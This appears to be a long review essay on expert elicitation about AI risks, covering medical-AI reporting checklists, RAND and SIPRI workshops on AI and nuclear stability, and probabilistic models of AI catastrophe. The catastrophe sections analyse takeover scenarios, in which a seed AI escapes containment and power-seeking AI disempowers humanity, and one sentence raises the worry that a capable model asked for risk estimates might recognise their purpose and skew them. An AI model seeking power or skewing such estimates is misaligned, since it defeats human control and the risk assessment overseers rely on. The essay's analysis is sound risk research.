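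Some researchers have adopted the new checklists quickly. *Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Cancer Survivorship Questions in Hong Kong*, which reports a study from spring 2026, includes a completed CHART checklist. *A Fine-Tuned Large Language Model Workflow to Support Risk of Bias Assessment* follows TRIPOD-LLM.

Martindale and colleagues suggested that journals' submission systems could automatically give authors the right checklist when they indicate their type of study. This would cost little and help authors who don't know that a guideline for AI exists. Somebody would still have to check the answers, which takes time. *Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials* examines whether language models could check papers against CONSORT-AI instead.

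### Better reports and better care

None of these audits tracked patient outcomes, so they don't show that better reporting improves care. Martindale's team did not assess whether the trials were biased or whether the AI systems worked. A badly designed trial can meet every item on a checklist, and Vasey and colleagues warned readers not to treat adherence as a sign of good methods.

The case for a benefit is therefore indirect. More complete reports should help hospitals and regulators reject weak systems and choose good ones, which should lead to better treatment for patients. Liu and colleagues cite some evidence that the general CONSORT checklist improved trial reports, but the effects on these decisions and on treatment are plausible but untested. Reporting the algorithm's version, for example, could help because companies update their software, and some sell systems on the basis of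 studies published years earlier. If a trial report doesn't name the version, a hospital cannot tell whether the evidence is about the product on offer.

### Overlapping rules, missing patients and slow revision

Reporting guidelines for medical AI now overlap. A study of a chatbot that advises patients could fall under both CHART and TRIPOD-LLM, and perhaps the checklist in *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* (2026). *Extension of the Consolidated Criteria for Reporting Qualitative Research Guideline* announces another guideline, for interviews and similar research that uses language models. The guidelines also differ in quality. *AI in Healthcare*, a summary of a review of these guidelines, separates those with a documented consensus process from others whose developers gave no details of their method or did not consult the people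 affected.

The organisers reply that most of the guidelines cover different kinds of study, so a researcher needs only one or two of them. This is convincing for CONSORT-AI and STARD-AI, because randomised trials and studies of diagnostic accuracy are easy to tell apart. It is less convincing for the three language-model checklists, which overlap in much of what they cover. Collins and colleagues showed one way to limit the number of checklists when they replaced the old TRIPOD checklist with one for all prediction models and told researchers to stop using the earlier version.

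Another complaint is that few patients take part. In the first TRIPOD+AI round, no participant named patient representation as a field of work, and in the second only three of 200 did. An item on whether a study had involved patients or the public got 69% support in the second round, below the 70% threshold. The steering group kept it for discussion anyway, and it is now item 19 of TRIPOD+AI.

Collins's team also held a meeting, not originally planned, with nine members of a patient and public group. Two of them later joined the consensus meeting. Their comments made the draft clearer, but the group's meeting took place after both Delphi rounds, too late for the panel to rate anything they might have suggested. Patients may have more to say about which groups of people a study should report on separately than about how to tune an algorithm. Africa was also poorly represented, with one participant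 in the second TRIPOD+AI round compared with 123 from Europe.

Slow revision is the most serious problem. *Developing specific reporting guidelines for diagnostic accuracy studies assessing AI interventions* (Sounderajah, Ashrafian and colleagues, 2020) announced STARD-AI in June 2020, and the guideline came out in September 2025. TRIPOD+AI also took five years. Its consensus meeting was in July 2022, four months before the release of ChatGPT. By the time the checklist appeared in April 2024, researchers were already testing chatbots on medical questions. TRIPOD-LLM followed nine months later.

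A Delphi process can be faster than this. Liu's team took 16 months from registering its project to publication. Many items also stay relevant as the technology changes. Researchers still need to report the AI's version, input data and errors, and the version matters even more for a chatbot, which its developer may update during a study. Items for new kinds of system are the most likely to be missing. The CONSORT-AI group discussed AI that keeps learning after doctors start using it, but left it out because there were no concrete examples in health care, and promised to return to it in a later version.

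Gallifant and colleagues call TRIPOD-LLM a "living document" that will change with the field. Frequent changes would keep it current but could make it harder to follow, because a study might begin under one set of rules and be submitted to a journal under another. Numbered and dated versions would solve much of this problem if authors state which version they used.

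## Expert workshops on AI and nuclear stability

Experts on nuclear weapons have less published evidence to use than the panels on medical AI, which could read trials before they voted. Governments keep secret where their missiles are, how they detect an attack and what software they use. Few people know both nuclear strategy and AI, and many of the nuclear specialists work for governments. Organisers have therefore often held workshops, where they can promise not to name participants and officials can speak more freely than in public.

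The workshops are usually about how AI affects strategic stability. Two nuclear powers have a stable relationship when neither would gain from striking first or fears that it must. This depends on each side believing that it has second-strike capability, meaning that enough of its weapons would survive an attack for it to retaliate. *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, 2020) adds the condition that neither side has a reason to build up its nuclear forces.

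These goals can conflict. Geist and Lohn (2018) explain in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* that threatening automatic and overwhelming retaliation is a good way to deter a surprise attack. In a crisis, the same threat could turn a misread signal into a war.

### RAND's workshops in 2017

RAND, where Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn worked, held three one-day workshops in May and June 2017 on how AI might affect nuclear stability by 2040. It held them under the Chatham House Rule, so participants could use what they heard but not reveal who said it.

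The first workshop, in Santa Monica, had 16 participants, many of them RAND researchers. The organisers assumed that future politics would be easier to predict than future AI, so they began with four political scenarios. In these, Russia gains a large lead over the United States in nuclear weapons, China catches up with both, Pakistan uses small nuclear weapons to make an invading Indian army withdraw, and a collapsing North Korea devastates its region. Participants worked out which forces each country would have and then looked for uses of AI that might interest that country.

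In San Francisco, 19 participants split into subgroups. Seven described themselves as working in AI, five in national security, three in both and four in neither. One subgroup, made up mostly of nuclear specialists, concluded that AI could track an enemy's missile launchers. Another, which included a prominent expert on generative adversarial networks, disagreed. In these systems, one neural network learns to produce fakes that another cannot detect. The subgroup argued that most machine learning can be fooled, so states could use such methods to hide their launchers.

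The 15 participants at the last workshop, in Arlington, included officials from the US Army, the Defense Department and the State Department. When the organisers asked how they would stop an enemy from tracking American missiles, they suggested attacking its sensors and communications instead of its AI. They reached no consensus on fooling the AI, possibly because most of them did not know the technical details, although a questionnaire would probably still have recorded an answer from each of them.

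Geist and Lohn sorted the opinions into three camps. "Complacents" thought the tasks that would upset the nuclear balance were too hard for AI. "Alarmists" thought AI would endanger the balance, and some would never trust an algorithm with any part of a nuclear decision. "Subversionists" stressed that an enemy could trick the AI, which might help or harm stability.

Geist and Lohn did not publish how many participants belonged to each camp. They wrote that participants overall agreed that AI had "significant potential to upset the foundations of nuclear stability" by 2040, which is hard to reconcile with the Complacents' expectation of almost no effect. There may have been few Complacents, since Geist and Lohn suspected that their participants cared more about AI safety than most of their colleagues did.

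### SIPRI's regional workshops

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) ran a larger series of workshops in 2018 and 2019, funded by the Carnegie Corporation of New York. Unlike RAND, SIPRI brought together experts from rival nuclear powers.

| Workshop | Region | Participants | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm, May 2018 | Euro-Atlantic | Over 35, from 14 countries | Essays by 14 experts |
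| Beijing, September 2018 | East Asia | From seven countries | Essays by 13 experts |
| Colombo, February 2019 | South Asia | Number not published | Essays by eight experts |
| New York, May 2019 | All three | Over 25, from 11 countries | Final report, 2020 |

SIPRI invited academics, officials, soldiers and engineers to the Stockholm meeting, including some from China, India, Pakistan and Russia. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a research institute, co-hosted the Beijing workshop, where participants twice split into smaller groups to build scenarios and discuss how to reduce the risks. The New York workshop, described in the EastWest Institute's *SIPRI Co-hosts Workshop in New York on the Impact of Emerging Technologies*, combined scenarios with a discussion of confidence-building measures, such as sharing information about military plans.

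SIPRI published three volumes of essays under the main title *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, covering the Euro-Atlantic region (2019), East Asia (edited by Saalman, 2019) and South Asia (edited by Topychkanov, 2020). The contributors signed their essays, so readers can see who disagreed with whom. When the editors cited remarks made at the workshops, they usually gave only the speaker's nationality, as in "one Chinese expert". Five SIPRI researchers wrote the final report. They often wrote that participants "seemed to agree" but gave no votes.

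### Finding hidden missiles

Russia and China put some of their missiles on trucks so that an enemy cannot destroy them all at once. AI might help to find the trucks by combining images and signals from many sensors. But a truck can move while a weapon is on its way. Ten minutes after the last sighting, a truck driving at 30 km/h could be anywhere within 5 km, an area of about 79 square kilometres. After two minutes, the area is only about 3 square kilometres.

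Geist and Lohn used an unpublished RAND model to estimate how many weapons an attacker would need to destroy one launcher with high confidence. It would take three 475-kiloton warheads fired from a submarine ten minutes away, or five 100-kiloton ones. One or two accurate nuclear cruise missiles would be enough if launched from close by, and even conventional weapons might work from a few minutes away. Geist and Lohn therefore suggested agreements to keep such weapons away from the launchers. This may be easier than controlling AI, since inspectors can count missiles more easily than they can check what a rival's software can do.

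For the same reason, a government may overestimate its rival's AI. If Russian leaders believed the United States could find their launchers, they might build more missiles, or fire their missiles in a crisis to avoid losing them, even if the American system worked badly. Geist and Lohn thought a system that almost worked might be even more dangerous than one that worked.

SIPRI's participants discussed a similar fear about submarines, the hardest nuclear weapons to find. Some scholars expect cheap underwater drones to change this. Boulanin and colleagues report that naval specialists are extremely sceptical, because water muffles and distorts the signals a drone would have to detect. But drones could watch the narrow passages that submarines use to reach the open sea, which would worry a country with only a few submarines, such as China.

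The argument about perceptions is plausible, but it can make almost any investment in AI look destabilising, whether or not the technology works. Boulanin and colleagues made the argument more specific by listing what a frightened government might do: join a race to develop AI, expand its arsenal, change its doctrine, put weapons on higher alert or automate retaliation. Observers could look for most of these reactions. The forecast would have been easier to check if participants had also stated which reactions they expected, and by when.

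### Advice and warnings within minutes

Even if no government lets a computer launch nuclear weapons, AI could advise the people who decide whether to launch them. Geist and Lohn thought that by 2040 AI might play parts of military wargames better than any human, and that commanders would then trust it at least as much as their human advisers. Some participants in the RAND workshops were convinced that people would never let a computer influence such decisions. Others could easily imagine it, and the difference seemed to be generational.

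There has never been a nuclear exchange, so neither such an AI adviser nor a human commander has real examples to learn from. An enemy could also hack the system, tamper with its training data or feed it misleading inputs. In one of Geist and Lohn's examples, an attacker finds a launch pattern that the AI classifies as safe even though missiles are in the air.

Time pressure makes these errors harder to catch. According to Boulanin and colleagues, automation speeds up warfare, which leaves commanders less time to decide and creates demand for more automation. Operators may then trust a machine too much, trust it too little, or be unable to take over when it fails. American Patriot missile batteries were involved in two friendly-fire incidents in Iraq in 2003 because their operators were unable to take over when the system failed.

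AI could also reduce the danger by improving early-warning systems. In 1983, a Soviet system reported an American attack, which the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged to be a false alarm. More reliable sensors and software would make such errors rarer. But greater confidence in a warning system also has a downside. Geist and Lohn warned that a government that thought it could predict escalation might take risks it would otherwise avoid.

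At SIPRI's workshops in Stockholm and New York, participants debated a modern version of the Petrov incident, in which a machine-learning system wrongly reports an attack. Some feared that operators would not question a system with a better record than the old one. A Russian expert replied that "Petrov incidents actually happen all the time" and that nuclear powers don't launch based on a warning from only one system. Others answered that a poor or frightened government might be less careful.

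The Russian expert's argument holds only if the systems fail independently. Suppose each of two systems gives a false alarm on one day in a thousand. If their errors are independent, both will give one on the same day about once every 2,700 years. If they learned from the same flawed data and always fail together, that will happen about once every three years. Boulanin and colleagues therefore recommended several types of sensor, different pattern-recognition algorithms and a check by trained humans.

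### Where the regions differed

In the Euro-Atlantic discussions, participants worried most about accidents between Russia and the United States, which keep nuclear weapons ready to launch within minutes. In one participant's scenario, a US ally loses control of an underwater drone and does not tell Washington. Russia detects the drone near its naval base at Murmansk, does not recognize it, and puts its forces on alert. American forces notice and do the same.

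East Asian participants talked more about unequal strength. Chinese and Russian experts feared that fast American conventional weapons and missile defences could destroy or block most of their countries' nuclear forces. According to Saalman, weaker nuclear powers hoped AI would offset some of their disadvantages but also feared it would help the strongest power most. One Chinese expert argued that US advances could turn China's second strike into a "third strike", after successive attacks had left it little chance to retaliate. The expert concluded that China would have to take countermeasures in advance.

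That remark weakens another of SIPRI's conclusions. Boulanin and colleagues thought a Chinese–American clash over an armed drone was unlikely to escalate to nuclear use, partly because China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first. That promise is a less reliable safeguard if experts in Beijing already discuss conditions under which it might not hold.

Participants considered geography the main problem in South Asia. India and Pakistan are so close together that their leaders would have only minutes to check a warning. Either country might also mistake the other's autonomous weapons in a disputed border area for preparations to attack. The contributors did not think AI could cause a nuclear war in the region in the foreseeable future, because neither country had adopted much military AI, but most expected AI to affect stability eventually.

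The contributors were more divided about remedies. The two Sri Lankan contributors wanted international restrictions on autonomous weapons, and one called for a ban before anyone deployed them. Topychkanov judged that a ban did not appeal to India or Pakistan, and other contributors preferred to begin with talks about doctrine. Saalman noticed something similar in East Asia, where some of the fullest proposals for arms control came from Japan and South Korea. None of these three countries has nuclear weapons, which may make restrictions more attractive to them.

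### The workshop as a method

Neither series produced probabilities, unlike the elicitations that supply inputs to models of AI catastrophe. Participants called scenarios "unlikely" or "not hard to imagine", but one person may use "unlikely" to mean 20% and another to mean one in ten thousand. Nobody can score such answers later, as with the Millennium Project's scenarios of 2050. A US participant complained that existing exercises were too linear compared with a real crisis.

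Workshop participants can identify each other even when the report omits their names, so a Pakistani researcher may hesitate to describe a weakness in Pakistan's command system in front of Indian colleagues. Topychkanov notes that researchers in both countries generally avoid discussing how their own nuclear weapons might be used or might fail, because this could look like exposing vulnerabilities. If no one at a workshop mentions a danger, that is therefore only weak evidence that the danger is small.

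The organisers also strongly influence the results. Geist and Lohn named their three camps themselves, and one of the names, "Complacents", is a label few people would choose for themselves. SIPRI's signed essays limit this influence better, though the organisers still chose whom to invite. The two series are also not fully independent, because the SIPRI researchers had read and cited Geist and Lohn.

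Workshops are better than questionnaires for finding out how something might happen. A survey could ask how likely a drone is to cause a nuclear war, but it would probably not have produced the idea of an ally that fails to report a lost drone. Workshop participants can also challenge each other with evidence. When SIPRI's experts discussed whether unmanned vehicles make escalation more likely, an American argued that losing one does a government less political harm than losing a crewed vessel. Boulanin and colleagues added that China seized a US underwater drone in December 2016 and returned it about a week later without serious damage to relations.

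Workshops also let experts from rival states talk directly. Geist and Lohn drew on Russian military journals and state media to describe Russian fears about American technology, whereas participants in SIPRI's workshops could ask a Russian expert about them. Such experts don't speak for their governments, but they can correct a misunderstanding on the spot.

Organisers could easily fix some of the weaknesses while keeping these advantages. Nuclear experts could give probabilities before and after a discussion, using anonymous keypads as the CONSORT-AI group did for its votes. This would show how far they disagreed and whether the discussion changed anyone's mind.

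### Workshops in 2025 and 2026

SIPRI held two more workshops on the subject in 2025, with more officials taking part. The first, a two-day workshop in June, covered the regulation of AI in nuclear and related systems and was part of a project funded by the German foreign ministry. That month, SIPRI also published *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Chernavskikh and Palayer, 2025), which covered the topic of the second workshop. At that workshop, held in Stockholm in September, diplomats and experts, including some from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, worked through three scenarios to see whether military AI creates new routes to nuclear escalation or makes existing ones more dangerous.

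Other meetings have treated nuclear weapons as one topic among several. RSIS's *AI’s Impact on China’s Security Strategy and Asian Regional Security* (2026) describes a workshop in Singapore that February, where the opening speaker said that political commitment to governing AI risks remained limited. The proceedings published by CISS (2025), a research centre in Islamabad, list talks on AI and nuclear deterrence by Topychkanov and by Jean-Marc Rickli, who had written for SIPRI's first volume. These events therefore share some experts, as the early conference polls did.

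The technology has moved faster than SIPRI's researchers expected in 2020, when they thought the latest advances would take many years, if not decades, to become military capabilities. Sethi's January 2026 policy brief, *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability*, says that militaries are increasingly building AI into nuclear command systems. APLN's March 2026 commentary, *AI is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia*, argues that the rapid adoption of AI in Indian and Pakistani conventional forces is already changing how a crisis might escalate. The Colombo volume had described adoption in both countries as modest, so its reassurance about a nuclear war caused by AI may be out of date.

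### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI the following month, and another in late 2025 on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control.

The 2024 statement could easily have come about without the workshops, because the principle that humans should control nuclear launches was older. The Soviet Union reportedly considered a fully automatic system of retaliation, known as Dead Hand, but chose a version that kept a human involved. Boulanin and colleagues noted that US military leaders had repeatedly rejected putting nuclear weapons on autonomous vehicles, and workshop participants reported general agreement among nuclear powers that humans should control any launch. The statement's timing and content are still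 consistent with some influence from the workshops. Chinese and American experts had attended them, and in 2020 Boulanin and colleagues had suggested that nuclear-armed states could agree that a fully automated command system was unacceptable.

The documented effects are smaller. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) brought RAND's findings to readers interested in defence, and SIPRI launched its East Asian volume in Seoul with the Swedish embassy. Germany funded the 2025 project, so at least one government wanted more of this work. None of this shows that a government changed its nuclear policy.

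The workshops may be more useful for working out what "human control" means. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) reports broad agreement on keeping it but disagreement among states and experts about how. A president with five minutes to accept or reject a machine's warning formally controls the decision, but that control may mean little if nobody in the room can tell how the machine produced the warning.

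## Expert estimates as inputs to models of AI catastrophe

At RAND's and SIPRI's workshops, experts described ways AI could contribute to a nuclear war but did not estimate how likely each one was. Risk modellers want both the descriptions and the likelihoods, so they use decomposition, in which they map the steps that lead from an AI system to a disaster and combine experts' estimates for each step.

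The method comes largely from nuclear engineering. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published WASH-1400, a study of reactor accidents. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first large-scale use of fault trees to estimate the chance of catastrophic failure in a complex system. A fault tree has the disaster at the top and branches down into the events that could cause it. An AND gate means all the events below it must happen, and an OR gate means one is enough. Suppose a reactor's main pump has a 1% chance of failing and its backup has a 10% chance. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.1% (0.01 × 0.10), and the chance that at least one fails is 10.9% (1 − 0.99 × 0.90).

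Engineers can take such figures from records of past failures. For AI catastrophe, experts have to supply most of them.

### A fault tree without numbers

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a tree for one much-discussed scenario. People build a "seed AI" that repeatedly improves itself until it is far more intelligent than humans in all respects, and it then uses its advantage to cause a global catastrophe. Six conditions must all hold:

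- Superintelligence of this kind is possible.
- Somebody creates the seed AI.
- Attempts to contain it fail.
- Human attempts to give it safe goals fail.
- It does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

An AND gate joins the six, so preventing any one of them would prevent this catastrophe. Barrett and Baum therefore also marked where interventions, such as boards that review risky research, might help.

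Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities to the events in their fault tree, because they thought that rigorous estimates would take much more research. They were also unsure of the tree's structure, and labelled one gate "AND/OR?". That gate concerns safety measures that developers can build into the seed AI before launch or take while it is improving itself. If either kind of measure is enough, both must fail for the AI to end up with unsafe goals, which calls for an AND gate. If both kinds are necessary, one failure is enough, which calls for an OR gate.

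If each of the two kinds of measure has an independent 30% chance of failing, an AND gate gives a probability of 9% and an OR gate gives 51%. Two experts could agree on every input and still differ more than fivefold in their results because they chose different gates. Barrett and Baum suggested assigning a probability to each version of the gate. If both versions were equally likely, the result here would be 30%, which matches neither expert's estimate.

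### MTAIR and the problem of shared terms

The Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project set out to map the whole debate, including its rival assumptions, rather than a single scenario. According to its summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), the team started from Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's diagram of the main disagreements. It added material from the literature and from conversations with experts, and built a software version that can take probabilities as inputs.

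In a field with a settled structure, the next steps would be routine. Experts would check the diagram and give a probability distribution for each uncertain quantity, and the team would run a Monte Carlo simulation. The simulation draws a random value for each input from its distribution, calculates the total, and repeats this thousands of times. The output is a range of totals with a probability for each part.

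The MTAIR team found that it was not ready to elicit expert estimates for its model. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* explains that asking for the date of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is unhelpful if respondents disagree about what the term means or reject the concept. The team had the same difficulty with "mesa-optimizers", AI systems that come to pursue their own objectives as a result of training. Researchers disagree about the definition, and those who aren't already concerned about the problem can hardly answer a question about it. A panel limited to people who can answer would be biased towards those who are worried.

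David Manheim, Ross Gruetzemacher and Julie Marble therefore began with a method from anthropology called pile sorting. They gave participants cards with terms from AI safety, asked them to group the cards, and discussed with them why they had put certain terms together. Participants could add missing terms or put a card in two groups. The researchers wanted to learn how each expert divides up the subject before asking for any numbers.

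When the team described this work, it had tested the method only internally and had no good way to summarise the results without discussing them at length. It also accepted that the map might be more valuable than any estimates. That is probably right for the most disputed questions, since an average of answers to different questions means very little. But pile sorting doesn't produce the numbers that some decision-makers need.

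### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) asked whether, by 2070, people will lose control of AI systems that gain power because power helps them achieve their goals. He divided the argument into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. The estimates were his own, not a panel's, and he worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. Superforecasters have since given their own estimates for the premises.

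| Premise, assuming those above it | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Developers can affordably build AI that plans, understands power and outperforms the best humans at tasks such as research, strategy or persuasion | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
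| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This permanently disempowers almost all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The full calculation is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051,

which Carlsmith rounded to 5%.

The third and fifth premises leave the most room for disagreement. A reader who thinks that safe systems will probably be much harder to build, and that trillion-dollar failures will probably get worse, might raise both from 40% to 70%, which makes the total 15.7%. A more optimistic reader who lowers both to 20% gets 1.3%. The two totals differ by a factor of twelve, even though the readers agree on the other four premises and neither is close to certain about these two.

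Carlsmith found the same instability in his own views. When he put in low and high estimates for the premises, his overall estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. He could have reached 10% without changing his worldview, by raising each of the first five probabilities by about a seventh, so that 65% became 74%, 80% became 91% and 40% became 46%.

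The last premise shows why totals from different models are hard to compare. Carlsmith gave a 95% chance that permanent, unintended disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Barrett and Baum's model assumes that losing control of humanity's future is not in itself catastrophic. A peaceful takeover by AI would almost certainly count as a catastrophe in Carlsmith's model but not in Barrett and Baum's.

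### From test scores to cyber risk

AI developers regularly test what their systems can do, but the scores don't measure harm. SaferAI, an organisation that works on measuring AI risk, has tried to link test scores to harm for cybercrime. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot on one step of one scenario, in which a criminal group tries to develop and deploy malicious software against a large company. Professional forecasters in another study had put the group's chance of success without AI at 25%.

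Murray's team picked five hacking puzzles from Cybench, a set of 40 that records how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. The times for the five ranged from seven minutes to five and a half hours. At a two-hour online workshop, experts estimated the group's chance of success if a given puzzle was the hardest its AI could solve. For each puzzle, they had seven and a half minutes to read and give an estimate, five to discuss it and two and a half to revise it.

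The experts put the chance at 30–35% with the AI models available at the time and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. These ranges come from very few people. Of the twenty experts invited, eleven accepted and seven stayed to the end, and the organisers removed the answers of two who had misunderstood the question.

The experts worked in two groups, which reached different conclusions. One group reasoned that many criminals have limited skills, so an AI that solves hard technical problems would help them a great deal. The other argued that puzzles are neat and isolated, while real operations are messy, so the AI would add little. Each group settled on its own argument, and much of the width of the combined range comes from the gap between the two groups. Swapping a few members might have changed the groups' figures. Murray and colleagues concluded that more puzzles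 of the same kind would not resolve the disagreement, and recommended trials that directly measure how much AI helps people with a realistic task.

The design may also have affected the estimates. The experts knew the 25% baseline, which could have anchored them, and they considered the puzzles in order of difficulty. Some said afterwards they had felt inclined to raise their estimate with each puzzle.

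SaferAI's researchers later modeled nine complete scenarios in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. To take invented figures, 100 groups that each make five attempts a year, with a 2% success rate and $1 million in damage per success, would cause $10 million in damage a year. If AI raised all four numbers by half, the total would be about $51 million, because 1.5 to the fourth power is about 5.1.

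For one of the nine scenarios, SaferAI ran a modified Delphi study. It approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They estimated each quantity alone, discussed their answers with superforecasters facilitating, and then estimated again. Each answer included a best guess, lower and upper bounds, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay between the bounds. Models of this kind often have tens of quantities, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) explains that experts must estimate each one for five levels of AI capability. This single scenario took eight weeks and cost $10,000.

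SaferAI then combined the answers in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. When someone enters new evidence, such as a better test score, the network recalculates everything that depends on it. A Monte Carlo simulation turned the experts' ranges into a range for annual damage.

In *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI reports that estimated damage rose with AI capability and uncertainty grew substantially. The experts had evidence about the AI systems of late 2025 but had to guess what stronger ones would do. The stage at which attackers were most likely to fail also changed as the AI improved, which could help defenders decide where to invest next. SaferAI has not yet checked its risk models against records of real incidents, and advises against basing decisions directly on the estimates without further validation.

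### Language models as simulated experts

The nine models require thousands of estimates, far more than nine people can provide. For the rest, SaferAI experimented with simulated experts. It wrote descriptions of five cybersecurity specialists with different skills and asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as each of them. One human expert then checked for implausible values in Claude's estimates of how much AI would help attackers.

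For the scenario that people had also estimated, the simulated panel gave reasonably similar probabilities but more conservative figures for quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage. These differences could compound, because the model multiplies the quantities together. If the simulated panel's figures for both were half of people's, the total would be a quarter as large.

Earlier evidence is also mixed. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), a paper on using language models as Delphi panels, cites a study in which language models' ratings of future scenarios correlated moderately with people's but had a positive bias.

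The five personas also lack the independence of five experts, because the same model wrote all the answers and may make the same mistake five times. Agreement between them is therefore weak evidence of how uncertain the estimate is. Jackson and colleagues raise a more unusual worry, that researchers are using AI systems to judge the danger of AI systems. A more capable model might recognise the purpose of the questions and skew its answers.

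The case for simulated experts is that the alternative is often no estimate. Few people understand both AI and a field such as biosecurity, and those who do have little time. A sensible compromise is to let a language model draft the estimates and ask human experts for the ones that affect the total most. The experts should give their estimates before seeing the draft, because a reviewer who looks only for implausible values will miss plausible mistakes.

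### AI and human-caused epidemics

For biological risk, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts for the probability of one outcome under several assumptions, rather than multiplying probabilities along a chain of steps. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the institute's summary of the 2025 study, describes a panel of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. They estimated the risk that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, either deliberately or by accident.

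In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put this risk at 0.3% for the year, rising to 1.5% if language models had reached several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. These annual risks amount to one such epidemic in about 330 years and one in about 67 years, respectively. If the higher risk lasted for a decade, the chance of at least one epidemic would be 14%.

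The 1.5% forecast is conditional on AI having these capabilities, so it is not an estimate of the overall risk in 2028. If the risk without them is 0.3%, and there is an even chance that AI will have them, the overall risk is 0.9%. The format separates the question about technology from the question about its consequences, so a reader can update the first answer when a new model comes out without changing the second.

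The participants also forecast how the risk would change under different safeguards. As a rough estimate from the two medians, a safeguard that cancelled AI's whole contribution would lower the annual risk from 1.5% to 0.3%. Measures that make dangerous biology harder for everyone could also lower the remaining 0.3%.

In 2025 Active Site ran a randomised trial of how access to language models affects people's laboratory skills, and forecasters tried to predict the result. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the superforecasters were more accurate than the experts in biosecurity and virology. After seeing the result, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large outbreak in 2028.

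Models of catastrophe usually lack this kind of evidence, which checks a step on the way to a disaster before the disaster happens. But it comes from only one trial, and skill in predicting its result may not carry over to predicting epidemics. The forecasters also thought that if a future trial found a fivefold improvement from AI, the likelihood of an outbreak would only double. A model that multiplied the risk by the measured improvement would have given a much higher figure. The forecasters evidently thought that laboratory skill was only one of the obstacles to causing an outbreak.

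### Missing pathways

Carlsmith acknowledged that his 5% was a lower bound even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI, and thought he would add a percentage point or two for routes that did not fit all six premises. Barrett and Baum put boxes labelled "other" in their tree. This makes the tree logically complete, but an expert has little basis for assigning a probability to such a box.

Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts, who suggested that many current models may in effect give lower bounds on risk. A lower bound is acceptable for comparing two safeguards but dangerous for certifying a system as safe. If a regulator allows a 1% risk and a model gives 0.8%, a single overlooked route to catastrophe could put the true risk over the limit.

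But models can also leave out things that prevent harm. SaferAI assumed that defences stay the same while attackers get better AI. A commenter on SaferAI's account replied that companies would spend more on security if their losses grew, and that governments might step in if the damage became very large. The commenter also said that more criminals would join in if attacks became more profitable, which would increase the risk. The total is a lower bound only if everything missing from the model would add to the risk, and for cybercrime that is doubtful.

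### Steps that are not independent

SaferAI also assumed that the factors in its models are independent, as most current models do. Jackson and colleagues think this assumption is rarely justified, because an AI system that is good at one step of an attack is likely to be good at the others.

The error can be large. If an attack has five steps and an AI system is equally likely to be strong, with a 90% chance of success at each step, or weak, with a 30% chance, the average for each step is 60%. An analyst who multiplies the five averages gets 7.8%. The correct calculation treats the two cases separately. A strong system completes all five steps 59% of the time and a weak one 0.2% of the time, so the overall chance is 29.6%, almost four times the analyst's figure.

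SaferAI replied that modelling the links would require experts to estimate additional quantities, and that bad estimates could do more harm than good. The number of links does grow quickly, from ten pairs among five factors to 45 among ten. SaferAI's design also avoids part of the problem, because its experts estimate each step for a stated level of AI capability and so do not average over strong and weak systems. But two systems with the same test score could still differ in ways that affect every step.

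Each of Carlsmith's probabilities assumes that the earlier premises are true, so he can multiply them without assuming that the premises are independent. But forecasters then have to fully imagine a world in which the earlier premises are true, which is hard. To estimate the fifth premise, they have to picture a world in which AI has already caused a trillion dollars in damage despite efforts to prevent it. A forecaster who still has today's world in mind will probably give too low a probability.

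### Long chains and direct questions

Another objection is that an argument with enough steps will produce a low overall probability, because people hesitate to give any step a very high one. If an analyst splits a forecast into ten steps and an expert gives each one 90%, the product is about 35%. If the correct figure for each step was 99%, the product would be about 90%. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has called this error the "multiple stage fallacy".

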